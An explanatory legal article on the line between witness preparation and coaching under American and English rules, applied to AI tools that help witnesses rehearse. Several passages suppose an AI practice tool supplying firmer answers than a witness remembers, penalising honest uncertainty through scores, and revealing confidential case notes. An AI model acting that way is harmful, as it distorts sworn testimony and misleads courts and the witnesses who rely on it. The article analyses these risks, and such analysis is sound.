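# Witness preparation and witness coaching when AI helps people get ready to testify

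## What separates preparing a witness from coaching one?

Witness preparation is any help a person gets before testifying in a legal case. The term is neutral and covers both a leaflet on where to stand in the courtroom and a week of practice questions in a lawyer's office. Coaching is improper influence on what the witness will say. People now go to AI systems for both kinds of help. In *R v FGD* (2026), a criminal case in the English Court of Appeal, the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination and received 24 likely questions and suggested answers.

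Everyone agrees that a lawyer may explain to a witness what an oath is and may not ask the witness to lie. The cases in between are harder, and countries treat them differently. American lawyers may rehearse a witness on the facts of the case, while English lawyers may offer only familiarisation, which means explaining the process and practising on unrelated facts.

Suppose a shop worker looked up from the till and saw a van hit a cyclist at the junction outside. The cyclist is suing the van driver, and much of the case depends on whether the van's light was red. The shop worker is certain about the collision but unsure about the light. She is a fact witness, someone who testifies to what they saw, heard or did, whereas an expert witness gives an opinion. In a few months lawyers will question her about what she saw, and she opens a chatbot to prepare.

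### How a witness gives evidence

At a trial, the shop worker first swears an oath, or makes a solemn affirmation, to tell the truth. A deliberate lie after that point can be the crime of perjury. The side that called her then asks its questions, a stage Americans call direct examination. The English call the testimony it produces evidence in chief. Her own side's lawyer generally may not ask her leading questions. The Civil Procedure Rules' *Practice Direction 57AC*, for English business courts, defines a leading question as one that "expressly or by implication suggests a desired answer" or puts information into the witness's mind. For example, "The light was red, wasn't it?" is a leading question, while "What did you notice about the traffic light?" is an open one.

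Cross-examination follows, and the opposing lawyer may ask as many leading questions as the judge will tolerate, such as "You were serving a customer, weren't you? You weren't watching the light at all." Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which govern trials in American federal courts, this questioning should keep to the subjects the witness's own side raised and to matters affecting her credibility. Much of the preparation people want is practice for this stage. Lawyers call this practice mock cross-examination, whether it uses the real facts or invented ones.

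Most American civil witnesses never testify in a courtroom. *The Anti-False Testimony Principle and the Fundamentals of Ethical Preparation* (Goldman and Winegardner, 2009) cites federal figures showing that 4,723 of 233,826 civil cases, about 2%, ended during or after a trial in the year to September 2008. Witnesses usually testify in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, typically in a law office with no judge in the room. The opponent's lawyer asks most of the questions and may go into matters that a trial judge would exclude. If the witness's account later changes, the other side can confront her with the transcript.

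In English civil courts, a signed witness statement normally replaces questioning by the witness's own side, so the shop worker might sign a statement in March and face only cross-examination in October. According to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the general rule is that the statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC is stricter. It requires witnesses to sign a confirmation that the statement contains only their personal knowledge and recollection, but it covers only the Business and Property Courts and so would not apply to a road accident case. An AI system that drafts a statement is composing the testimony itself, whereas one that runs a practice session can only influence it.

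### Why courts want the witness's own recollection

The judge or jury did not see the accident, so they test the shop worker's account by comparing it with the other evidence and watching how it holds up under hostile questions. Both tests depend on the account being her own. If she is repeating what the cyclist's brother told her, cross-examining her about where she was standing won't reveal what he was in a position to see. Agreement between witnesses also loses value when their accounts aren't their own. A second person who remembers a red light adds to the evidence if she remembers it separately, but may add nothing if the two witnesses talked it over first.

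In *R v Momodou*, a 2005 English judgment that the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *R v FGD*, Lord Justice Judge wrote that witnesses should give their own evidence, "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said". New York's highest court said in 1880 that a lawyer's duty is to extract facts from the witness, "not to pour them into him" (quoted in Gaal and DiLorenzo, *Horse-Shedding the Witness*).

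A witness's doubt is part of her recollection too. If the shop worker tells the court that she isn't sure about the light, the court learns something useful, which is that a person with a clear view of the crash did not register the colour. If somebody talks her out of that doubt and she testifies firmly that the light was red, her evidence becomes worse, even if the light really was red, because the court will give her certainty more weight than her memory supports. A witness can also be pushed to claim doubt she doesn't have. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), an ethics opinion for lawyers, accepts that a lawyer may explain that "I do not recall" can be a truthful answer, but it treats the advice "the less you recall the better" as encouragement to lie.

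### Fabrication and contamination

Rules on coaching address two harms, fabrication and contamination. Fabrication is testimony that the witness, or the person helping, knows to be false. The shop worker fabricates if she feels sorry for the cyclist and decides to say the light was red. Contamination happens when outside information changes a witness's memory or account, and the witness may not notice. Her memory is contaminated if she reads a post about "the van that jumped the lights", thinks about the crash every day for six months, and by the trial can picture a red light and sincerely believes she saw it.

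Lord Justice Judge wrote in *Momodou* that a dishonest witness will quickly work out how to improve the testimony. He added that an honest witness may, without realising it, shift the emphasis of their testimony to fit what seems a more accurate or better remembered version of events.

A lawyer can deceive a court through a witness who sincerely believes what he says. Goldman and Winegardner describe a lawsuit over illness from asbestos in which a witness has only a hazy memory of the products on the factory floor. The injured person's lawyer persuades him that he really did see cartons of the defendant's brand there. Goldman and Winegardner find it hard to blame such a witness at all, and he would not be guilty of perjury, which requires knowingly testifying falsely.

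The oath and the threat of prosecution work on people who know they are lying. Cross-examination largely depends on this too, because a liar has to keep track of an invented story, while a witness who believes a false memory does not and may withstand questioning better. Courts therefore have to deal with contamination mostly by preventing it, through control over how people talk to witnesses. Practice Direction 57AC takes this approach. It starts from the premise that memory is "fluid and malleable" and directs lawyers to ask open questions and keep the number of drafts low, because repeatedly revisiting a draft may corrupt recollection.

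### Wydick's three grades

In *The Ethics of Witness Coaching* (1995), the law professor Richard Wydick proposed the classification that later American writers argue over. He defined coaching broadly, as anything a lawyer does that changes the witness's account of what happened, even if the lawyer means no harm. (The American Bar Association's opinion reserves the word for unethical or ethically questionable conduct, which is closer to ordinary usage.) Wydick sorted coaching into three grades, based on what the lawyer knows and how openly the lawyer acts.

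In Grade One coaching, the lawyer openly induces a witness to give testimony the lawyer knows is false. In Wydick's example, a lawsuit depends on how far apart two people were standing. The lawyer knows the distance was about 150 yards, but tells an eyewitness, the client's best friend, that anything under 100 yards would be very helpful and asks, "Could you help us out on that?" The friend is now quite sure the distance was less than 100 yards.

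In Grade Two the lawyer sends the same kind of message by implication. Wydick imagines a lawyer asking a witness to a business meeting whether an executive made three damaging statements, X, Y and Z. The witness is certain that the executive did not say X or Y, but adds, "I think she may very well have said Z." The lawyer goes back over the answers, and the witness confirms being certain about X and Y. The lawyer then suggests that the witness simply doesn't know one way or the other about Z, and the witness replies, "Yeah, I guess that's right." The lawyer has no idea what the executive actually said, but does know that the witness had a belief about Z, which the summary erased.

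Commentators disagree about whether the witness in Wydick's Grade Two knows what the lawyer is doing, though the lawyer has done wrong either way. Gaal and DiLorenzo describe a witness who does not realise what is going on. Goldman and Winegardner think Wydick meant a witness who takes the lawyer's hint, so that both can deny it later. They fault him for leaving out the witness whom the lawyer tricks, as in the asbestos case.

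Grade Three is unintended alteration. In the shop worker's case, for example, the cyclist's lawyer, who does not know what colour the light was, asks her, "Where was the bike when the van came through the red light?" She answers the question about the bike. But the question also assumes the light was red, and a month later she remembers it that way, though nobody has lied or asked anyone to lie.

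Wydick held that Grade Three coaching interferes with the search for truth but is not grounds for discipline, because the American rules forbid helping a witness to testify *falsely* and this lawyer does not know that the new version is false. Goldman and Winegardner reject that conclusion, arguing that it would let a lawyer feed a witness any convenient detail and stay within the rules by not finding out whether it was true. They would let a lawyer suggest a change only when the lawyer reasonably believes it is accurate. Their argument is strong against deliberate suggestion but weaker against the clumsy question about the bike, where the lawyer did not notice suggesting anything.

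Wydick's practical advice is more useful for that sort of accident. He proposed that before each question, lawyers should check first that they are not openly or indirectly asking for testimony they know is false, then that they have a legitimate reason for the question, and finally that they are wording it in the way least likely to damage the testimony. "Tell me what you saw at the junction" passes the last check.

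Grade Three deserves the most attention when AI helps a witness prepare. The other two grades require a helper who knows that the testimony, or the account of the witness's memory, is false. A chatbot has only what the user typed, and the shop worker doesn't know what colour the light was. Unless a user says they plan to lie, the more likely danger is that the account changes and nobody in the conversation can tell whether it became more or less accurate.

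### Six kinds of help, from least to most intrusive

An AI system could help the shop worker in several ways, and they reach into her account to different depths.

1. Explaining procedure. The system describes who will be in the room, what the oath means and what cross-examination is for. None of this touches the accident.
2. Asking practice questions. The system plays the van driver's lawyer. With invented facts, say a theft from a warehouse, she gets used to the pressure and her memory of the crash stays out of it. With the real facts this is rehearsal, and the questions themselves can carry information.
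3. Commenting on delivery. "Slow down" and "let the lawyer finish the question" are harmless. "Sound more confident about the light" looks like the same kind of advice, but it changes her evidence.
4. Suggesting wording. A better word can make her meaning clearer, or replace it. Training slides from the US District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2017) include a lawyer who restates a witness's account as "what you are really saying": the client was "being severely beaten" and responded by stabbing his attacker. The witness says yes. The lawyer then reminds the witness to be honest and accurate at trial.
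5. Supplying answers. The system writes out what she should say when the lawyer asks about the light. Lee (2025), in *The Ethics of Witness Preparation*, recounts a New Jersey case in which a recording caught a lawyer telling a client during a recess that "the answer has to be, yes". The judge declared a mistrial and dismissed the claim for good.
6. Matching the account to someone else's. She pastes in the cyclist's statement and asks the system to remove the inconsistencies. The two accounts now agree, and their agreement proves nothing.

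The list is ordered by how intrusive each practice is, which does not always match what the law allows. Practice questions about the real accident are among the less intrusive and are routine in America, but English lawyers are forbidden to use them. American lawyers may suggest wording, and may tell a witness what others will say and ask her to reconsider, so long as they do not help her testify falsely. A conversation can also become more intrusive without anyone intending it. For example, the shop worker asks what questions the van driver's lawyer is likely to ask her, and the system also adds a model answer under each one.

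### Who is asking

The same request can come from four kinds of people, and different rules bind each of them.

Under their professional code, lawyers can get into trouble for preparing a witness too little or for going too far. Failing to prepare a witness can be an ethical violation, according to the American Bar Association, and going too far can end a career. Gaal and DiLorenzo report that a New York lawyer told a client's friend to "downplay" how often they had met before a trial. The friend testified to three meetings when there had been five or six, and the lawyer lost a practice of twenty-five years.

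A client with a lawyer, such as the van driver, has no professional code to follow, but the lawyer can catch a bad suggestion if the client mentions the chatbot. A self-represented litigant has no such check. If the cyclist sues without a lawyer, he has to work out what he must prove and is also his own main witness, which gives him a strong incentive to let his legal case shape his testimony. Practice Direction 57AC excuses self-represented litigants from the certificate that a lawyer must otherwise sign, but they still have to confirm that the statement is their own account in their own words.

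The shop worker belongs to the fourth group, witnesses who are not parties. She has nothing to gain from the result, which is much of the reason a court would believe her. She probably has no lawyer, since the lawyer who calls her to testify represents someone else. The American conduct rules bind lawyers, and Wydick's definition of coaching covers only what a lawyer does, so neither applies to a witness alone with a chatbot. She is still bound by the oath, perjury law, and any order the judge makes, including a sequestration order, which keeps witnesses from hearing or learning of each other's testimony.

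## What may an American lawyer do to prepare a witness?

American lawyers have wide freedom to prepare a witness, as long as they do not help her testify falsely. Most of the debate is over what counts as helping and how much the lawyer has to know before the help becomes misconduct.

The main rules are the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that binds nobody until a state adopts its own version. The versions differ in places, and courts and state regulators enforce the local one, with penalties up to disbarment.

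### The duty to prepare and the ban on false testimony

Rule 1.1 requires competence, including "thoroughness and preparation", and Rule 1.3 requires diligence. In the road accident case, the cyclist's lawyer would fail in these duties to the cyclist by calling the shop worker without first finding out what she saw. John Applegate, whom the American Bar Association quotes, wrote in 1989 that practical guides for lawyers treat a failure to interview witnesses as "a combination of strategic lunacy and gross negligence".

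Preparation can also be defended as a matter of fairness to the witness. Another article titled *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* points out that the questioner examines witnesses for a living, knows every side of the case and is not under oath. The witness is usually new to testifying, and one careless answer can permanently damage her credibility.

Rule 3.4(b), however, forbids a lawyer to "counsel or assist a witness to testify falsely", whether or not the witness is a client. Three related rules address similar conduct.

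| Model Rule | What it adds | What the lawyer must know |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4(b) | Bans counselling or assisting false testimony, and unlawful inducements to witnesses | The text on false testimony does not mention knowledge, but the Restatement's parallel rule requires it |
| 1.2(d) | Bans helping a client commit a crime or fraud, including perjury | That the client's conduct is criminal or fraudulent |
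| 3.3(a)(3) | Bans offering false evidence to a court, and requires the lawyer to put it right on learning the truth later | That the evidence is false |
| 8.4 | Bans dishonesty, conduct that harms the administration of justice, and breaking a rule through someone else | Depends on the part of the rule |

Rule 1.2(d) concerns clients, so it would apply to the van driver's lawyer preparing the van driver but not to the cyclist's lawyer preparing the shop worker. Rule 3.3 continues to apply after the witness has finished testifying. Rule 8.4 is a catch-all; New York, for example, used its version to discipline a lawyer who encouraged a client to misrepresent where a slip-and-fall accident had happened.

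"Knows" means actual knowledge, but a lawyer's denial doesn't settle whether the lawyer knew. *The Ethical Preparation of Witnesses*, an article on Colorado's rules, explains that if any reasonable lawyer must have known the testimony was false, the law treats this lawyer as having known. In *Patsy's Brand v. I.O.B. Realty*, a 2002 New York case, a federal judge sanctioned a law firm for letting a client submit a false affidavit. The client insisted that the affidavit was true, but the firm had other evidence, and the judge held that "no reasonable lawyer would believe it".

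That inference doesn't help much with the shop worker. The cyclist's lawyer has no idea what colour the light was, and a reasonable lawyer in the same office would have no idea either.

### What the American Bar Association permits

The Model Rules do not list acceptable methods of preparing a witness. The American Bar Association's ethics committee supplied a list in August 2023 in *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (Formal Opinion 508). The opinion is advice on how to interpret the rules, and state law prevails where it differs from the opinion.

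A lawyer may remind a witness that she will be under oath, stress the importance of telling the truth, and explain the procedure and the strategy of the case. Many of the permitted practices concern how the witness behaves. The lawyer may advise her on clothes and demeanour, and tell her to stay calm, let the questioner finish, answer only the question and not guess. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Corner Article* links the advice against guessing to both the duty of competence and the duty of candour to the court. These duties do not always conflict, since a witness who refuses to guess is both safer under cross-examination and more accurate.

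Other items on the list concern the substance of the witness's account. The lawyer may ask what she remembers, explain where her testimony fits in the case, and show her documents or physical evidence to refresh her memory. The lawyer may also identify likely cross-examination, suggest words that make her meaning clearer, and tell her what other witnesses are expected to say, then explore her version of events in light of that testimony.

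Suppose a bus passenger is going to testify that the light was red. The cyclist's lawyer may tell the shop worker about that testimony and then ask her again about the light. If she now says it was red, the lawyer has followed the list but still doesn't know whether she remembered the color herself or picked it up from what the lawyer told her.

### What it condemns before testimony

The American Bar Association names five clear violations: advising a witness to testify falsely, helping a witness to do so, advising someone to disobey a court order on evidence or trial procedure, offering a witness an unlawful inducement, and arranging for a witness to be absent. Most of the cases it cites are blatant. Georgia's highest court disbarred a lawyer who had told six witnesses to name a fictitious man, "David Thompson", as the father of a child. A New Jersey lawyer gave a client, who was actually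 an undercover detective, a memo of invented facts to use as testimony.

Paying for testimony is unethical even when the lawyer asks for the truth. In 2017 Nevada suspended a lawyer who had offered a witness $7,000 for "honest testimony" supporting certain facts and threatened him with the consequences of perjury if he testified otherwise. In most states a lawyer may still pay a witness reasonable compensation for time spent preparing, as long as the payment does not depend on what the witness says.

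Subtler pressure also counts as coaching. The opinion opens with a scene from the television series *Deadwood*, in which a lawyer visits Jack McCall, who has shot Wild Bill Hickok in front of a saloon full of people. The lawyer asks whether Hickok ever killed a relative of McCall's, "possibly a brother in Abilene". McCall thinks about it and repeats the phrase, and the lawyer pats his knee and leaves without having told him to say anything.

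Another example is "programming" a witness. In 2006 a California disciplinary judge found that a prosecutor had "tampered with the heart of" a pathologist's testimony by secretly coaching the pathologist, who had performed an autopsy. The committee accepts that in less extreme cases the law has not settled how far a lawyer may script a true account.

### "I do not recall"

A lawyer may tell a witness that "I do not recall" can be a truthful answer, but the American Bar Association treats telling her "the less you recall the better" as the ethical equivalent of telling her to testify contrary to fact. A witness can therefore testify falsely about her own memory. By the same reasoning, if the shop worker has no memory of the light but swears that she remembers it being red, her testimony should count as false even if the light was red.

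A witness can hear permitted advice as an instruction to claim not to remember. *Drawing the line on ethical witness preparation* (Humiston, 2023), written from Minnesota's office for regulating lawyers, discusses a lawsuit that Abby Grossberg, a former Fox News employee, brought against Fox. Grossberg alleged that before her deposition in another case, lawyers left her with the understanding that she should answer "I do not recall" whenever she could. She also alleged that they scowled or shook their heads when she gave practice answers that were truthful but implicated others.

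These were allegations, and Humiston at first felt some sympathy for the lawyers, since most people who prepare witnesses have winced at an answer. But the complaint also showed how differently a witness may understand advice that a lawyer considers ordinary. Humiston recommends telling the witness explicitly that "I don't recall" is acceptable only when it is true, and checking that the witness does not take it for the preferred answer.

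An AI practice tool could send the same message through scores instead of facial expressions. If it gives the shop worker's answer "I'm not sure about the light" two stars out of five, she learns that a different answer would score higher.

### Rehearsal under the Restatement

The clearest authority for rehearsing testimony is section 116 of the Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers, published in 2000 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement summarises the law and is not a statute, but courts and ethics committees rely on it heavily. Under section 116, as quoted in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *England & U.S.*, preparation "may include the rehearsal of testimony", and a lawyer may invite a witness to give truthful testimony that favours the client. Opinion 508 does not include the word "rehearsal" in its list of permitted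 practices.

The cyclist's lawyer may play the role of the van driver's lawyer, ask the shop worker about the real crash, stop her to discuss an answer, and then ask again. But the lawyer may not help her testify falsely about a material fact, meaning one that matters to the case.

The Restatement allows lawyers slightly more than Opinion 508 does in using other people's evidence to prepare a witness. In Opinion 508, the committee refers to exploring the witness's version in light of that evidence. According to *Legally Permissible Witness Preparation*, a practitioners' guide from Lawyer Trial Forms, the Restatement lets the lawyer ask the witness to *reconsider* her recollection. A lawyer who asks this at least hints that her first answer was unwelcome.

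A popular rule of thumb, repeated in the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Horse Shedding a Witness*, is that a lawyer can instruct a witness how to testify but should not tell her what to say. The rule is easy to remember and covers most situations, but it is stricter than either text. Both authorities allow a lawyer to suggest a word, which is a way of telling the witness what to say.

Rehearsal can also make witnesses less effective. Humiston has seen witnesses perform badly because they were trying to give the answers they thought the lawyer wanted instead of describing what they remembered.

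### When the lawyer supplies an AI practice tool

ABA Construction Forum Division 1 (2025), a blog for construction lawyers, already recommends using AI to prepare witnesses. It suggests asking AI to find inconsistencies in earlier depositions and to write a mock cross-examination in a variety of tones. Colleagues can then ask the client these questions, so a lawyer can read each one before the witness hears it.

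Suppose instead that the cyclist's lawyer loads the case file into a practice tool and sends a link to the shop worker, who uses it alone at home. No bar opinion from 2025 or 2026 appears to address this directly. Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a list of ethics opinions and guidance updated in July, covers seventeen jurisdictions, and none of its summaries mentions preparing witnesses. The list is not exhaustive, but the bars have mostly focused on drafting and invented case citations.

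The nearest guidance is the Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), which concerns chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and for taking on new clients. Oregon lawyers are responsible for any chatbot they make available to clients or prospective clients, and they must understand how it responds and be able to monitor its communications and modify its responses. The same reasoning would apply well to a practice tool for a client. The opinion's wording does not cover the shop worker, who is neither a client nor a prospective one, but it is hard to see why a lawyer should owe less care with a witness whose independence matters more.

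**Supervision.** Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers who work for them act in line with the lawyers' own duties. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) extends this duty to AI vendors, whose contracts and safeguards the lawyer must evaluate. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the software itself, treating the supervision of "technological agents" as part of the duty of competence. California lawyers must not let an autonomous system communicate legal advice without meaningful supervision.

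According to the National Law Review, Alabama's bar similarly concluded in 2026 that a lawyer who uses an AI tool without basic checks on how it works and what it gets wrong has not met the duty of competence.

These opinions mostly assume that a lawyer can review the output before it does any harm. With a legal brief, the lawyer can look up every citation before filing. In a practice session, however, the witness reads a suggested answer as soon as the tool produces it, so the lawyer cannot review it first. The lawyer therefore has to start supervising before the witness gets access to the tool, by testing whether it supplies answers, assumes disputed facts or passes on what other witnesses said. Reading the transcripts afterwards is still worthwhile, because it can show the lawyer that something went wrong.

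**Confidentiality.** Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's July 2024 general opinion on generative AI, requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into a self-learning tool, which may reuse what it receives. In other situations, as the Washington State Bar Association quotes the opinion, whether to consult the client depends on the client's expectations, the scope of the work and the sensitivity of the information. Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to the representation, which is more than attorney-client privilege covers. Where consent is required, it must come from the cyclist, who is the client, even though the shop worker does the typing.

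If the case file contains the lawyer's notes on the weak points of the claim, the practice tool may also reveal them to the shop worker when it explains why a question is likely to be asked. She owes the cyclist no duty of confidentiality, and the van driver's lawyer can ask her what she learned.

### Is the lawyer answerable for the tool's answer?

The Washington State Bar Association holds the lawyer, not the tool, responsible for the work, and the State Bar of California makes lawyers fully responsible for AI outputs. Neither bar was considering a witness who repeats a suggested answer under oath. Under the Model Rules, the result in that case depends on what the lawyer did and knew.

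A lawyer who sets up the tool to push witnesses towards "red", whatever they remember, is counselling false testimony, even if the message comes through software.

Now suppose the lawyer had no such plan but reads the transcript. The shop worker typed that she wasn't sure about the light, the tool suggested "I clearly saw that it was red", and she practised that sentence four times. The lawyer still doesn't know what colour the light was, but does know what she first said about her memory and where the new sentence came from. Calling her to repeat it without first asking what she remembers would invite a finding that the lawyer knowingly offered false evidence about her memory. That finding becomes much harder to reach if she now sincerely believes that she saw red.

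A lawyer who gives a witness the link to an AI tool and never reads a transcript may have the best defence to a charge under Rule 3.4(b), which is an uncomfortable result. Under Model Rule 5.3(c), a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or, as a supervisor, learned of it in time and failed to act. A lawyer who knew nothing of the misconduct did none of these things. That lawyer could still be charged with incompetence or poor supervision, because those charges concern the lawyer's carelessness and do not require proof that the testimony was false.

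Some lawyers hire trial consultants to help witnesses present themselves. The Jury Expert (2010) argues that the practice is safe because the lawyer is "vicariously responsible" for keeping the consultant within the rules that bind attorneys. The article is a defence of hiring consultants, but its account of who is responsible also suits an AI tool. However, a consultant can understand an instruction not to suggest facts and can later explain what happened in the room, while a lawyer using an AI tool has to rely on testing and on the record the tool keeps.

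### Honest contamination and the cross-examination reply

The main criticism of the American rules is that they cover deliberate lies but not good-faith preparation that contaminates a witness's memory. Lee gives the example of a lawyer who describes the symptoms associated with a drug to a possible victim before asking what she experienced. The description may shape her memory even if the lawyer meant only to be thorough. *Aren't You Really Telling Me...?* (Alcorn, 2008), an article for Arizona lawyers, opens by quoting a speaker who says, "Do we implant memories? Yeah, probably we do," and then denies that this is wrong.

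The criticism is largely right about the text of the rules. Rule 3.4(b) addresses false testimony, and Opinion 508 allows lawyers to give a witness new information in several ways without first asking for her own account. Advising a witness not to guess protects her only if she can tell that she is guessing.

The traditional reply is that cross-examination will expose a coached witness. The US Supreme Court gave this reply in *Geders v. United States* (1976), where it held that a trial judge went too far by barring a defendant from speaking to his lawyer during an overnight break in his testimony. The American Bar Association quotes the Court as saying that opposing counsel is "not without weapons," since a prosecutor may ask about the extent of any coaching and use the answers to attack the defendant's credibility in closing argument.

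This works reasonably well when the witness knows what happened. The van driver's lawyer can ask the shop worker how many times she practised, who first mentioned a red light and whether anyone suggested an answer. The lawyer can also ask these questions at a deposition. Attorney-client privilege may block some of them when the witness is a client, and Lee notes that much coaching goes undetected for this reason.

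Cross-examination works badly against a sincere false memory. An AI tool might leave the cross-examiner better off than a conversation in a lawyer's office would, because a saved transcript could show that the tool's question used the words "red light" before the witness did. Whether the van driver's lawyer could obtain the transcript depends on privilege and work product, the partial protection for material prepared for litigation.

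## Why does English law forbid rehearsing the evidence?

English judges forbid rehearsal because they think practising answers about the real facts can change a witness's evidence even when everyone is honest. Unlike an American lawyer, an English barrister breaks the rules by rehearsing a truthful witness on the facts, even if the witness's evidence does not change.

### The disturbance at Yarl's Wood

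The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's 2005 decision in *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)*, which arose from a disturbance at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire, on the night of 14 February 2002. Custody officers from Group 4, the private company that ran the centre, restrained a woman who was trying to go to church in another wing. Male detainees saw this through the window of a locked door and smashed it. The violence lasted for hours, and fire destroyed half the building. In August 2003, after a trial of almost four months, a jury convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder, and each received four years in prison.

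The prosecution depended largely on what the custody officers remembered, such as who had stood behind the window and who had broken it. Several officers recognised Momodou there, but one thought a different defendant had broken the window.

Before the trial, solicitors instructed by Group 4 had arranged training for some of these officers. Athwal reports in *Yarl's Wood trial*, a campaigning account sympathetic to the defendants, that the training company used a case study about a fictional "Butlins Detention Centre" for asylum seekers, and that nobody kept a record of the discussions. According to Epstein and Williams, in *Within boundaries*, the officers trained together. An officer could therefore hear how colleagues would describe events much like the real ones. The training did not reliably produce good witnesses. Athwal reports that the prosecution's own barrister called one officer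 the "worst witness ever seen", although that officer had received at least six hours of training.

Both sides agreed at the trial that the training was "wholly inappropriate and improper". The judge told the jury that he agreed and added, "There is no place for witness training in our country". He withdrew the case against one defendant because the evidence came largely from trained witnesses, but he refused to halt the trial of Momodou and Limani.

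The Court of Appeal upheld that decision. Lord Justice Judge accepted that a third party's conduct could, in an extreme case, make a fair trial impossible even if the prosecution had done nothing wrong. But here the jury knew about the training and had heard the trial judge condemn it, so they could allow for it when weighing the officers' evidence, and he trusted juries' "strongly developed sense of fairness".

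That trust is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the ban. If an officer cannot tell which parts of his memory have changed, the jury cannot tell either and can only believe him less overall.

### The reasoning in paragraph 61

Lord Justice Judge set out those reasons in paragraph 61, which the Court of Appeal reproduced in *R v FGD*. He started from an older rule that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with each other or see each other's statements. This rule stops a witness from tailoring her account to fit another's and protects her from an unfounded suspicion that she did.

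He then argued that training carries a similar risk even when the witness trains alone with "someone completely remote from the facts of the case". This is the least obvious step, since such a trainer has no other version of events to pass on. He said the witness may still come to sense, perhaps unconsciously, which parts of her account don't match what others are saying or are "not quite what is required".

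Suppose the shop worker practises with a trainer who has never heard of the accident. He asks her three times how she could see the traffic light from the till, and hardly asks about the collision. He has told her nothing about the crash, but she now knows which part of her account sounds weak. If she is dishonest, she will invent a reason for having looked up. Even if she is honest, she may decide she must have looked up, because that version now seems more accurate, and speak about the light more firmly than before.

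The dangers "dramatically increase" when several witnesses train together, because each hears the others' versions and may change her own to match. Athwal reports that another witness at the Yarl's Wood trial, a trainee psychologist, received counselling after the fire, and that somebody at one session told her to cut out newspaper articles about it. She later identified a defendant after seeing a photograph of him in handcuffs in a local paper, although she had not named him in her earlier statements to the police. The judge excluded her evidence.

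Lord Justice Judge conceded that contamination is not inevitable, but he considered the risk constant. A flat ban spares courts from having to decide in each case whether contamination occurred. In paragraph 61 he cited four earlier cases about contact between witnesses, but no research on memory. Psychologists can test his claim that one-to-one practice can alter an honest account.

### What the professional rules forbid

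Barristers, the specialist advocates of the English courts, must not "rehearse, practise with or coach a witness in respect of their evidence" under rule C9.4 of the Bar Standards Board's *Part 2*, the code of conduct in its Handbook. A separate rule, C9.3, forbids them to encourage misleading or untruthful evidence, so a barrister can breach C9.4 even when the evidence is true. The wording is current, since the Handbook version in force from 5 May 2026 changed only two passages of guidance, according to Stott (2026) in *Latest additions to BSB Handbook (Version 4.9)*.

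The rule for solicitors, who usually run the case and take the witness statements, is worded differently. The SRA's *Code of Conduct for Solicitors, RELs, RFLs and RSLs* forbids them from seeking to influence the substance of evidence, including by persuading witnesses to change it.

The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, gives the most detailed account of the boundary between preparing and coaching a witness in *Witness Preparation* (2005), last reviewed in November 2025. This guidance does not bind the regulator or a disciplinary tribunal. The Bar Council warns that trying to persuade a witness to change her evidence is a contempt of court, though persuading her to tell the truth may not be.

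The Bar Council objects to giving witnesses suggested questions, even without answers. If an anxious witness asks what the other side will ask, a barrister can probably mention in general terms that a particular incident may come up, but "priming the witness with suggested questions" would break rule C9.4. A barrister could not, for example, hand the shop worker a list of likely questions about the traffic light.

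Barristers have more freedom to discuss evidence with witnesses than the ban suggests. They may tell a witness about evidence that conflicts with hers and warn her that a court may find her version hard to accept. In civil cases they may also ask about topics that could arise in cross-examination and discuss the weaknesses of the evidence. The cyclist's barrister could tell the shop worker about the bus passenger's account of a red light, as an American lawyer could. If she keeps to her own account, the barrister should record it in her statement.

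This permission is hard to reconcile with paragraph 61, because a lawyer who uses it tells the witness exactly where her account differs from someone else's. The best defence is that a lawyer sometimes has to raise a conflict to find out whether a statement is correct, and can do so without drilling the witness in her answers.

### Practising on invented facts

Familiarisation covers the layout of the court, the order of events and each person's role. Lord Justice Judge welcomed it because witnesses should not be at a disadvantage for not knowing how a trial works. The Bar Council also lets barristers give general advice on how to answer questions, much as American lawyers do.

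The invented facts in a mock cross-examination must not resemble those of the witness's own case, and the purpose must be only to make her familiar with the process and confident in it. Barristers must refuse to take part if there is any risk of giving her evidence a "specious quality", which Coltart (2025) explains as helping a witness sound plausible even though the evidence is incorrect. The warehouse theft would suit the shop worker, but a lorry hitting a pedestrian at a crossing would be too close to what she saw, because she would probably answer from her memory of the van.

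The Court of Appeal set further safeguards for outside firms that train witnesses for criminal trials, summarised in The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005). A lawyer should normally supervise the training, and nobody involved should have personal knowledge of the matters in dispute. The firm should keep its materials and a record of who attended. If the witness starts discussing the real case, the trainer must stop the discussion, explain the danger of contamination and record the warning.

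Defence lawyers must also tell the trial judge that the training took place, a duty Coltart criticises. No statute requires the defence to disclose witness training, and disclosure exposes a defendant to hostile questions about it in front of the jury. Coltart suggests asking the judge to rule before the trial that training is irrelevant if it followed the guidance.

Epstein and Williams, who are barristers and directors of a training firm, point out that a witness playing a scripted role has less emotional investment than she would in her own case. One way they describe to address this is to cross-examine her on personal topics she has chosen. They mention that Roman Abramovich had familiarisation training before defeating Boris Berezovsky's £5 billion claim in the High Court, where the judge praised his careful answers. They concede that he might have testified just as well without the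 training.

Permitted training can also count against a witness. Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a civil judge who remarked that a witness whom others called "very talkative and effusive" did not seem so in the witness box, and noted that this witness had received more than four hours of training. In *Regina v Salisbury*, a 2004 criminal case, Mr Justice Pitchford was less concerned. He thought that knowing the process gave trained witnesses no unfair advantage, and that their credibility would not ultimately be judged by how at ease they seemed.

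### How far the ban reaches in civil cases

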